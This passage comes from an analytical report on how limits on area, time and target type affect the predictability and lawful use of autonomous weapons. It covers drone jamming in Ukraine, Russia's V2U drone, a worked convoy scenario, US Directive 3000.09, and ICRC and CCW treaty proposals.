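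This last arrangement seems the best of the three for a drone with a long mission, because the commander benefits from supervision for as long as the link lasts. But the tighter limits have to work without the operator's help, and a drone that is outside the smaller area when the link fails must reach that area without attacking anything on the way. Where jamming is routine, as in Ukraine, the commander should expect the drone to spend much of its time under the tighter limits and judge its usefulness accordingly.

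### Safety across the whole targeting process

CNA argued in 2018 that diplomats discussing autonomous weapons paid too much attention to the person who pulls the trigger. Its report found that about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers expecting an attack mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men digging on a ridge. The soldiers' attack killed one girl and wounded four.

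More time does not always help. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground, who had to decide on the attack, never heard this. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

CNA proposes moving decisions to earlier stages, when people have more time. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area. It also planned where to place troops and snipers to make them less likely to need artillery or air strikes. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions. This is encouraging, but commanders changed several things at once in a changing war, so nobody can be sure how much each measure contributed. Ekelhof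 (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, also argues that any analysis of human control should start from how armed forces choose targets in practice.

The F/A-18 case supports CNA's argument well. Its report lists several earlier decisions that could have prevented the shootdown, including where planners placed the batteries, whether they set up return corridors, and whether crews compared their tracks with those of other radars. The Tornado case also supports the argument, because a narrower target profile, a different route or having the missing IFF codes might have saved the aircraft before anyone had to decide within a minute.

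The Vincennes case fits less well. Better coordination with civilian air traffic control would have helped, but the ship already had the correct data and the crew misread it. The crew needed clearer displays and somebody to challenge the mistaken reports in the last few minutes before the ship fired.

A person can also catch mistakes that everyone earlier in the process missed. Scharre describes an American attack on a mobile radar in Serbia in April 1999. The crew of an F-15E used a camera to steer a bomb towards coordinates from their operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With about three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. An autonomous weapon sent to the same coordinates would have spared the church only if its designers had enabled it to recognise one.

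CNA calls human judgement essential, but it wants states to focus on reducing unintended engagements instead of insisting on a particular form of control. That would allow an autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. However, nobody can observe how many unintended engagements a weapon causes until it is in use, and rare failures may take years to appear. By contrast, an inspector can check before a war whether a weapon has a stop control, a trained operator and a working link.

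Several of CNA's earlier safeguards are limits on what the weapon may attack or what it will encounter. A return corridor keeps friendly aircraft away from a battery, and a target profile based on Iraq's actual missiles would have matched fewer of the aircraft that still came near. Neither safeguard would have required the Patriot crews to be more alert.

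## What the limits cost in combat

A limit that keeps a weapon away from civilians or friendly aircraft can also keep it from reaching the enemy. The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence of what armies gain by relaxing such limits, because jamming there often cuts drones off from their operators before they can attack. Most of these drones still attack only targets that a person has chosen. A few seem to search for their own targets, but outsiders know little about what they hit.

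### How jamming cuts the link

The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting strong noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, Russian forces use portable jammers to protect valuable equipment out to about 200 or 300 metres. They also have larger jammers that cover much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

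The link can also fail without a jammer if a hill or building blocks the signal. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds. A lorry at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where it used to be.

Portable jammers affect a drone mostly in its last few hundred metres, which helps explain why engineers automated the final approach first. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If the pilot has already picked out a tank from outside the jammed zone, the software only has to keep the drone pointed at it for that time, and doesn't have to recognise it as a tank. The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, follows a moving object that stands out from its background once the operator has locked on to it, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. If the link then fails,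 the drone continues its attack.

The Ukrainian military calls this last-mile navigation. A drone that uses it is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target, and its operator gives up little predictability. The main risks are that the software switches to another vehicle passing near the target, or that civilians arrive when the pilot can no longer call off the attack. Both risks grow if the drone locks on from further away, because the approach takes longer (36 seconds from 1 km at the same speed).

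Last-mile navigation is no help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. For this case, VGI-9, a Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has flown through the jammed zone. The pilot can then look for a target, provided the jamming does not extend that far.

Another solution is a drone that unwinds a fibre-optic cable as it flies, which keeps the pilot in control throughout because there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable's weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance. The figure covers only one Ukrainian force, but it shows that an army under heavy jamming can give up some range instead of some control.

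### Hit rates with final guidance

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that small, cheap attack drones usually have a success rate of 10–15%, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. CSIS estimates that, overall, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

These rates are estimates that several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on, not measurements by CSIS. A company that makes guidance systems has an interest in a high figure. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but its numbers imply a range of three and a half to eight times.

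If the estimates are roughly right, the gain is still very large. At a success rate of 15%, an army needs 6.7 drones on average for each hit, and at 75% it needs 1.3. CSIS similarly reports that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. New operators can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day.

But CSIS cites no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the guidance. Commanders may give the better drones to their better crews, or save them for easier targets, such as tanks in the open. Part of the gain also comes from making up for pilots' lack of skill. The success rate with the guidance is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of a highly skilled pilot without it.

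These rates also don't include what the unsuccessful drones hit. A drone that crashes in an empty field and one that hits a passing car both count as failures. A person chose the target in every case, so the rates aren't evidence of how often a drone would choose correctly by itself.

Drones with such features were also still rare. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that in June 2026 pilots still flew drones towards the target by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the flight.

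### Drones that search for their own targets

A drone that loses contact long before it reaches the enemy can attack only if it can also find a target on its own. The best-documented example is Russia's V2U. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine, and that its key feature was the ability to search for and select targets using AI (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Recovered drones contained a camera and a small Nvidia computer. *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (Calibre Defence) notes that this hardware can run recognition software, but that the drone's abilities depend on how well its makers trained that software.

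At first, an operator could also fly the V2U manually through a Ukrainian mobile network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. CSIS reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating. This is strong evidence that the later drones flew without an operator, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a modem could also fly to a preprogrammed location. The software reportedly included YOLOv5, a widely used network for recognising objects in images, which makes it more likely that the drones were looking for targets.

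CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled and then attacked. If this account is correct, whoever approved the planned mission had not approved the attack. But the first V2U without a modem was found months later, so an operator may have been able to stop these drones, or may even have redirected them. CSIS infers from markings on the wings that V2Us recognise one another by sight, but says it cannot confirm this.

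The evidence of autonomy in other Russian drones is weaker. TechSpot quotes a Ukrainian officer who says the MS001, a version of the Shahed attack drone, can identify targets and choose the most important. One wrecked MS001 contained a radio modem, so its operators may have been in contact with it. The maker of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian drone boats. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like that of a drone steered by a person.

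Ukrainian companies also claim more capabilities than anyone has documented in use. The maker of ZIR, a guidance kit, told CSIS that its software can detect infantry, tanks and civilian cars, lock on from 1 km away and operate on its own for up to 3 km. The company said that a drone that also has an open-source autopilot can go to a zone and destroy targets there without any communication. Another company, The Fourth Law, already supplies the front with guidance modules that cost $50 to $100. It plans for the pilot only to launch the drone and mark a point on a map, but it was still testing the software that would find targets when CSIS spoke to the company.

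Ukrainian forces have done something more modest. In December 2024 they attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. The following month, NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) described more than a dozen gun turrets near Kyiv that use AI against incoming drones. The turrets' task is closer to Phalanx's than to hunting for vehicles on a road.

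The Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* in June 2025. In July 2026, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* still judged that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy on the drone itself, though it said Russia had come closest with the V2U. Confusingly, it also says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

CSIS calls a drone fully autonomous only if it can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. A weapon can fall well short of that standard and still be an autonomous weapon. The Harpy, for example, only has to pick out a radar signal. A V2U without a modem is probably an autonomous weapon too, even if CSIS is right that nobody has fielded full autonomy.

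### The case for relaxing limits

CSIS calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's drones share. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones and jamming cuts off 60 of them before their pilots have chosen a target. If 75% of the other 40 succeed, the army gets 30 hits. If it let the 60 search for targets on their own and half of them found and hit an enemy vehicle, the total would double to 60. But the commander would have to accept not knowing what happened to the 30 cut-off drones that did not hit one.

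People are also scarce. According to CSIS, a strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. At that rate, flying 100 drones at once would take 300 to 600 people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month against an enemy with more soldiers, so it has good reason to have each person manage several. Software can also react faster than a pilot whose picture arrives three seconds late.

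Supporters of autonomy also want to keep their own troops out of danger. CSIS cites an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026, whose two crew members were rescued in an operation involving 155 aircraft. Drone crews are at risk too. Russia's Rubicon unit has become good at striking the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian crews rely on, and a drone that flies in radio silence doesn't need them.

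Much of this benefit does not depend on letting a weapon choose its targets. Remote control kept the infantry out of the attack near Lyptsi. Automatic flight and last-mile navigation save work and training while a person still picks the target. The case for relaxing limits is strongest where nobody can see the target before launch and any control link will be lost before the drone reaches it.

Better recognition might make such searches safer. People interviewed by CSIS said that the range at which software recognises targets in combat had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km, and that the software could detect decoys and camouflage that deceive people. However, a longer range does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, and commanders could cancel out any fall in the false attack rate by searching larger areas.

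CSIS argues that the United States should begin experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia gains experience in combat. This is a reasonable argument for more trials, and it doesn't require relaxing limits in war before those trials produce results.

The Pentagon is moving towards using far more drones. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own command beneath it. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30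 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting initial operations.

Congress would have to authorise a command of this kind, although according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Despite the name, the command would not necessarily field autonomous weapons. Its stated mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, and people could control many of them remotely. But if the Pentagon buys drones faster than it trains operators, commanders will have a strong reason to let the drones do more by themselves.

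### Friendly forces, adaptation and missing evidence

Soldiers near the front are among the people most at risk from a drone that searches for targets on its own. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, helps units keep track of one another's drones and tell friend from foe, but a drone with no radio cannot receive its updates after launch. Infantry walking at 4 km/h can move 2 km in half an hour, so an area that was clear of friendly troops at take-off may contain them by the time the drone arrives. Ukrainian units already struggle to avoid jamming their own side's drones, which suggests they would also find it hard to keep every drone's boundaries up to date.

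*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (UNIDIR, June 2026), includes an exercise that shows how close together the two sides can be. An army has to break through a line of trenches on a 500-metre front, in fog, and may use autonomous weapons to cover its engineers as they advance. The compendium lists friendly fire among the risks. If the engineers reached the first trench ten minutes early, a weapon permitted to attack people there could attack them, even if it had stayed within its sector and time limit.

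The enemy will also adapt. Removing the radio defeats jamming, but not smoke, netting or decoys. The V2U navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the ground. Snow or heavy shelling could change how the ground looks, and the drone could then get lost and leave its operating area.

CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers must continually retrain their recognition software on new battlefield images to keep up with Russian decoys and camouflage. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system, Mushtra-E, that can retrain such software in the field using images from a unit's own drones. When software is retrained this quickly, crews may fly a version nobody has tested thoroughly. Armies at peace have the further problem that they lack Ukraine's large supply of recent images of enemy equipment.

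Above all, there is very little evidence about mistakes. Neither Ukrainian intelligence nor CSIS reports how often the V2U attacks the wrong target. Most of what outsiders know comes from Ukraine, which is fighting Russia and can examine only the drones it recovers. Russia may not know much more. CSIS says Russia is learning from every engagement, but a drone that cannot transmit sends back no pictures of what it attacked. Russian forces could send a second drone to watch, but it would need its own communications link.

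A commander deciding whether to allow a wider search needs at least a rough false attack rate for the V2U, which a count of successful strikes cannot provide. The missing evidence does not prove that the V2U is inaccurate. It might make fewer mistakes than a tired pilot with a poor video signal, and pilots also kill civilians.

### A convoy at a canal bridge

In another exercise in the compendium, a commander might be tempted to relax several limits at once. Two imaginary states, Alpha and Beta, are at war. A Beta supply convoy is driving at night through farmland with canals, villages and some civilian traffic. It includes two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries special munitions or air defence parts, but Alpha does not know which. Alpha wants to attack at a canal bridge, before the convoy enters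 a more populated area. Cloud will make Alpha's sensors less effective within the hour.

Persi Paoli and colleagues offer several ways to use autonomous weapons here and leave users to judge whether each would be lawful. They describe the uncertainties without giving numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the convoy has a 50% chance of arriving within 15 minutes of the expected time and a 90% chance of arriving within an hour of it. It has an 80% chance of using the bridge and a 20% chance of turning off onto farm roads.

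Alpha can confine the weapon to the bridge, which 40 civilian vehicles cross each hour, or let it search a wider area that includes the farm roads and a village, where it would encounter 200 an hour. The weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle. If it may also attack military trucks, it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a target, because these trucks look much like ordinary lorries.

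| Area and time | Chance the convoy comes within reach | Civilian vehicles seen | Wrong matches, armoured vehicles only | Wrong matches, military trucks as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 15 minutes | 40% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Bridge, 60 minutes | 72% | 40 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Wider area, 15 minutes | 50% | 50 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Wider area, 60 minutes | 90% | 200 | 0.2 | 4 |

With the tightest limits, the convoy is more likely than not to get past, and Alpha's soldiers may later face the weapons it delivers. Allowing the full hour at the bridge raises the chance of meeting the convoy by 32 percentage points and adds 0.03 wrong matches if the weapon attacks only armoured vehicles. Searching a wider area for 15 minutes raises the chance by 10 points and adds 0.04 wrong matches. It is therefore better to relax the time limit here. If the convoy were as likely to take the farm roads as the bridge,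 the two changes would be about equally worthwhile.

The cloud makes the longer search less attractive. If the cloud arrives after half an hour and triples the rate of wrong matches, a weapon that may attack trucks would make 1.6 wrong matches in the hour instead of 0.8, three quarters of them in the second half hour. Stopping the search when the cloud arrives would avoid those later wrong matches, but would miss a convoy that was running late.

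Adding military trucks to the target profile multiplies the number of wrong matches by 20, whatever the area and time. The commander might still want to add them because they carry supplies, and an attack on only the armoured vehicles could leave all the cargo intact. But a wrecked armoured vehicle on a narrow bridge might block the road and hold the convoy there until a person could inspect the trucks through a drone's camera. The blocked road would also trap civilian drivers, and even a correct attack could hurt people in a car just behind the target.

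No limit on area or time would let the weapon distinguish the vehicle with the special cargo. It may look like any other commercial lorry, so a target profile that covered it would cover them all. If a quarter of the civilian vehicles are lorries, the weapon would encounter two or three in 15 minutes at the bridge and 50 in an hour across the wider area. Alpha's orders allow attacks only on positively identified military objectives, so Alpha has to wait until someone can identify the vehicle, either by watching or from better intelligence.

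Wood and colleagues argue that context and limits on use usually matter far more than the system itself in deciding whether its use is acceptable. The convoy example supports this. A weapon limited to armoured vehicles at the bridge for an hour would have a 72% chance of meeting the convoy. Using the same weapon and software for an hour across the wider area, against trucks as well, would raise that chance to 90% but produce 100 times as many wrong matches.

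All of this depends on numbers the commander may not have. Alpha's drones could count the traffic the same evening, but only earlier tests could show how often the weapon mistakes a car for an armoured vehicle in poor light.

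## Rules that require limits

Few existing rules would tell a commander whether to let an autonomous weapon operate for 15 minutes or an hour. American policy requires a weapon to stay within the limits its commander intends, and the law of war requires the commander to foresee roughly what the weapon will do. Neither sets a maximum area or time. States have argued for years in Geneva about whether a treaty should go further.

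### What the American directive limits

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 set only a time limit. A weapon had to complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it couldn't, it had to stop or request input from a human operator before continuing. In 2023 the Department of Defense added geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could presumably include weather or altitude. The requirement to stop or request input now applies to all of these.

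A loitering munition that its commander has confined to a 5 km square for 20 minutes must stop or request instructions when that time is up. By a natural reading, it must also do so if it can no longer determine whether it is inside the square. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can't request instructions, so it must stop.

The directive sets no maximum area or duration that a commander may intend. A search of 1,000 square km for six hours would satisfy this provision as long as the weapon stayed within those bounds. Other provisions require commanders to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but they set no numerical limits either.

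Officials have sometimes judged a weapon's search area too large. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (CNAS, 2021), by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a munition for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (about 160 square km). It passed its tests, but the US Department of Defense never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let an operator check targets, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

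The formula for false attacks suggests why they worried. If the weapon searched all 160 square km without finding a launcher, the chance of a false attack would be 15% at a rate of 0.001 per square km and 80% at a rate of 0.01.

The US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that could wait for long periods and release a torpedo at a passing submarine. It ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The narrow target profile and empty environment made a short time limit unnecessary. Both versions of the directive exclude mines, so CAPTOR would not have needed the approvals that the directive requires for other autonomous weapons.

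### Testing and approval

The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as anticipated against an adapting enemy. The 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence" that it will, and only against realistic and practicable countermeasures. The new requirement is weaker but closer to what testing can show, because testing can't rule out rare failures. The directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

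The 2023 version also requires the armed services to watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a quick correction produces a new version that has had little testing. The Department of Defense originally required verification and testing after any change that followed the first operational tests. The current text still requires "appropriate" testing, but gives DOT&E more say over what counts as appropriate. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

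Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, the officials check that the design can keep to limits on time and area. They also check that the weapon and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review, they check the test results, training and controls, and confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

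Several groups of weapons are exempt from this review. One group is supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, provided they attack objects and not people. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. A Phalanx on a drone boat could therefore qualify, although there is less reason to let a gun act faster than people can when no crew is at risk.

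Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the commander's limits can determine whether a weapon belongs in this category. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets. A missile fired this way at one known tank formation is exempt, but one intended to search a valley for any tank of a certain model is not, because under the directive a type of target is not a "specific target group".

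An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Adding pickup trucks to the targets of a weapon that previously attacked only tanks would probably require one. It is less clear whether retraining its network on newer pictures of the same tanks would, even though this could change its behaviour in every situation.

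The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate provision still requires a legal review of every weapon the directive covers.

The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, although many people, even inside the department, believe it does, according to Lawfare. Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through one, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited in the same article. Four years later, officials were still declining to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

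### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have completed one without releasing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to its rules.

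The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which would be difficult with a drone that has no radio. Its definition of robustness includes performing well outside intended operating conditions, where testers usually have the least evidence. It does not mention limits on area, targets or munitions.

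A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was concerned a hurried rewrite could weaken safeguards, including the rule that limits weapons to a geographic area. He pointed out that an ally might close its bases to American forces after an accident, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing one. He also asked what protects civilians in the countries that host those bases (Gallego, 2026).

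Congress may write some of these rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement. According to Liang, the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop weapons, and that weapons record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply some of the missing evidence on false attacks. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Liang was unsure whether the Senate rules would become law.

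The 2023 directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. It doesn't list Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command, which was planned later. According to Vincent, the new command is to have "service-like authorities". An update to the directive would also need to make clear who submits the weapons the command buys.

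The administration has also tried to stop suppliers from setting limits. In January, Hegseth ordered AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then acted against the company. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the June memorandum orders agencies, with limited exceptions, to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. If agencies carry this out, the limits on American weapons will depend more on the directive and on Congress.

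### Work's principles for commanders

Work thought the 2012 directive gave commanders too little guidance on what to do once they had a weapon. The seven principles he proposed in 2021 did not themselves become official policy. They require a responsible human chain of command to set a weapon's objectives and limits. They also allow only people to decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and those people remain responsible for the result.

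The principle closest to predictability is that anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must know enough about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present, to judge whether the attack is lawful. If commanders later find evidence that the weapon is behaving unexpectedly, they must act on it, and any unintended attack on civilians must be investigated.

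Under Work's proposal, no one would have to supervise the weapon after launch. It would be allowed to find and attack targets by itself within the legal, geographic and time limits that people have authorised. His example is the Sensor Fused Weapon, whose 40 warheads strike within seconds of release. If a person had to approve each attack, the weapon would require 40 operators. He warns that such rules could lead commanders to use unguided weapons, which might kill more civilians. In the Second World War, half of the American bombs dropped on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets.

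This is a good argument against compulsory supervision for a weapon that spreads 40 warheads over a known column of tanks. It is weaker for a drone that hunts for hours, because there is time to get a person's approval and the commander knows much less about what the drone will encounter. Work partly accepts this, since he says the need for supervision depends on time and area. But he leaves that judgement to commanders, and his principles don't specify how large an area has to be before a commander should want a person watching.

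### How the law links predictability to lawful use

Commanders must make predictions to follow several rules of IHL, although no rule requires a weapon to be predictable. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid excessive harm to civilians.

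The rule on excessive harm concerns expected harm, so applying it depends on what the commander can reasonably foresee. Suppose a drone with several missiles will search 50 square km, and each false attack would kill four civilians. Its commander knows only that the false attack rate is between 0.001 and 0.01 per square km. The expected number of civilian deaths is then between 0.2 and 2. If the military advantage could justify 0.5 expected deaths but not 2, the commander can't tell whether the attack is lawful.

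Cutting the area to 5 square km reduces the range to between 0.02 and 0.2. The commander still doesn't know the true rate, but even the worst case is now acceptable. A limit can therefore make up for some ignorance about the weapon, if the commander has a believable upper bound on its errors.

Lawyers may disagree about whether mistaken attacks fall under the rule on excessive harm or the duty to verify targets, but a commander has to consider them either way. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Not every mistake is a violation, and the law doesn't set an error rate that is always acceptable.

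Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Nobody can do this once a weapon is out of contact, so the commander has a legal reason to keep the flight short.

The protocol also requires states to review new weapons and decide whether the law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could find a weapon lawful to use in the open ocean but not near a port. That finding protects people only if crews receive it as an order or engineers build the limit into the weapon.

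### What the ICRC wants

The ICRC agrees that existing law restricts autonomous weapons, but thinks states interpret that law too differently for it to be enough. Since 2021 it has recommended a treaty prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would probably cover a weapon that kept learning after launch.

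Besides the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature, it proposes limits on how long, over what area and on what scale an army uses a weapon. It would allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and would require supervision that lets a person intervene in time.

These limits are meant to let a commander judge every possible strike in advance, a requirement set out in the ICRC's 2026 paper on IHL. This is feasible for a few square kilometres of sea over ten minutes, but hardly feasible for a district full of traffic over three hours.

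The proposal would probably rule out using a Harpy to search a wide area for hours. Although the Harpy's target profile is narrow, its crew could not know that no civilians were near the radars. The ICRC would see that uncertainty as the reason for the rule. An air force trying to protect its pilots from those radars would see the restriction as a serious loss. It might ask why it may bomb the same radar from a crewed aircraft with civilians nearby if the expected harm is not excessive. The ICRC's best answer is that the aircraft's crew or planners can weigh the harm at a radar they already know about.

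### The draft in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, has worked on a draft that could become part of a treaty or remain a set of guidelines.

Under the draft of December 2025, states could use an autonomous weapon only if they could anticipate its effects and limit them as the law requires. The draft listed limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, as well as a defined perimeter for the weapon and a restriction to military objects. The list covers most of the limits that designers and commanders already use, but it gives no figures, so two armies could both claim to follow it even if one let its weapons operate for ten minutes and the other for ten hours.

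By August 2026 the text no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. Without that restriction, a state could argue that its weapon may search for ordinary lorries or bridges as long as it meets the general rules of IHL. The earlier wording would have excluded such targets, and engineers and lawyers could have checked the weapon's targets against that category before launch.

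The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Just Security notes that the UN had called for a treaty by 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban. The United States and Russia opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations at the Review Conference in November 2026.

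The conference instead gave the experts a mandate to continue by consensus until 2028. The draft remains under discussion, but the states that blocked supporters of a treaty in November can do so again in 2028. Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would produce a stronger text more quickly, but probably without the states whose armies are most likely to field these weapons in large numbers.

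### Fixed limits or commanders' judgement

Treaties have set numerical limits on weapons of this kind. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the person who laid them losing control of them. A CCW protocol, amended in 1996, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Combined with a backup that deactivates the mines, this mechanism must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails 10% of the time, the backup may fail no more than 1% of the time.

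The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sets more detailed design limits. It exempts from its ban weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than 4 kg, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The Sensor Fused Weapon has 40 warheads, so it does not qualify. The United States has not joined the convention.

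Inspectors can count submunitions and time a self-destruct mechanism, but an area limit on a drone is usually a software setting that an army could change the day after an inspection. Treaty limits on the number of missiles or the type of sensor would be easier to check, but checking them wouldn't show where the army sends the weapon. Investigators might reconstruct that from flight records, if the army kept them and agreed to hand them over.

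A single area limit would also be too strict in some places and too loose in others. The table compares a rule that limits each weapon's search area to 10 square km with a rule that limits the chance of a false attack to 1% per flight. The false attack rates are invented.

| Surroundings | False attacks per square km | Chance of a false attack over 10 square km | Area allowed under the 1% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
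| Open sea | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 100 square km |
| Desert | 0.001 | 1% | 10 square km |
| Farmland | 0.01 | 10% | 1 square km |
| Town | 0.1 | 63% | 0.1 square km |

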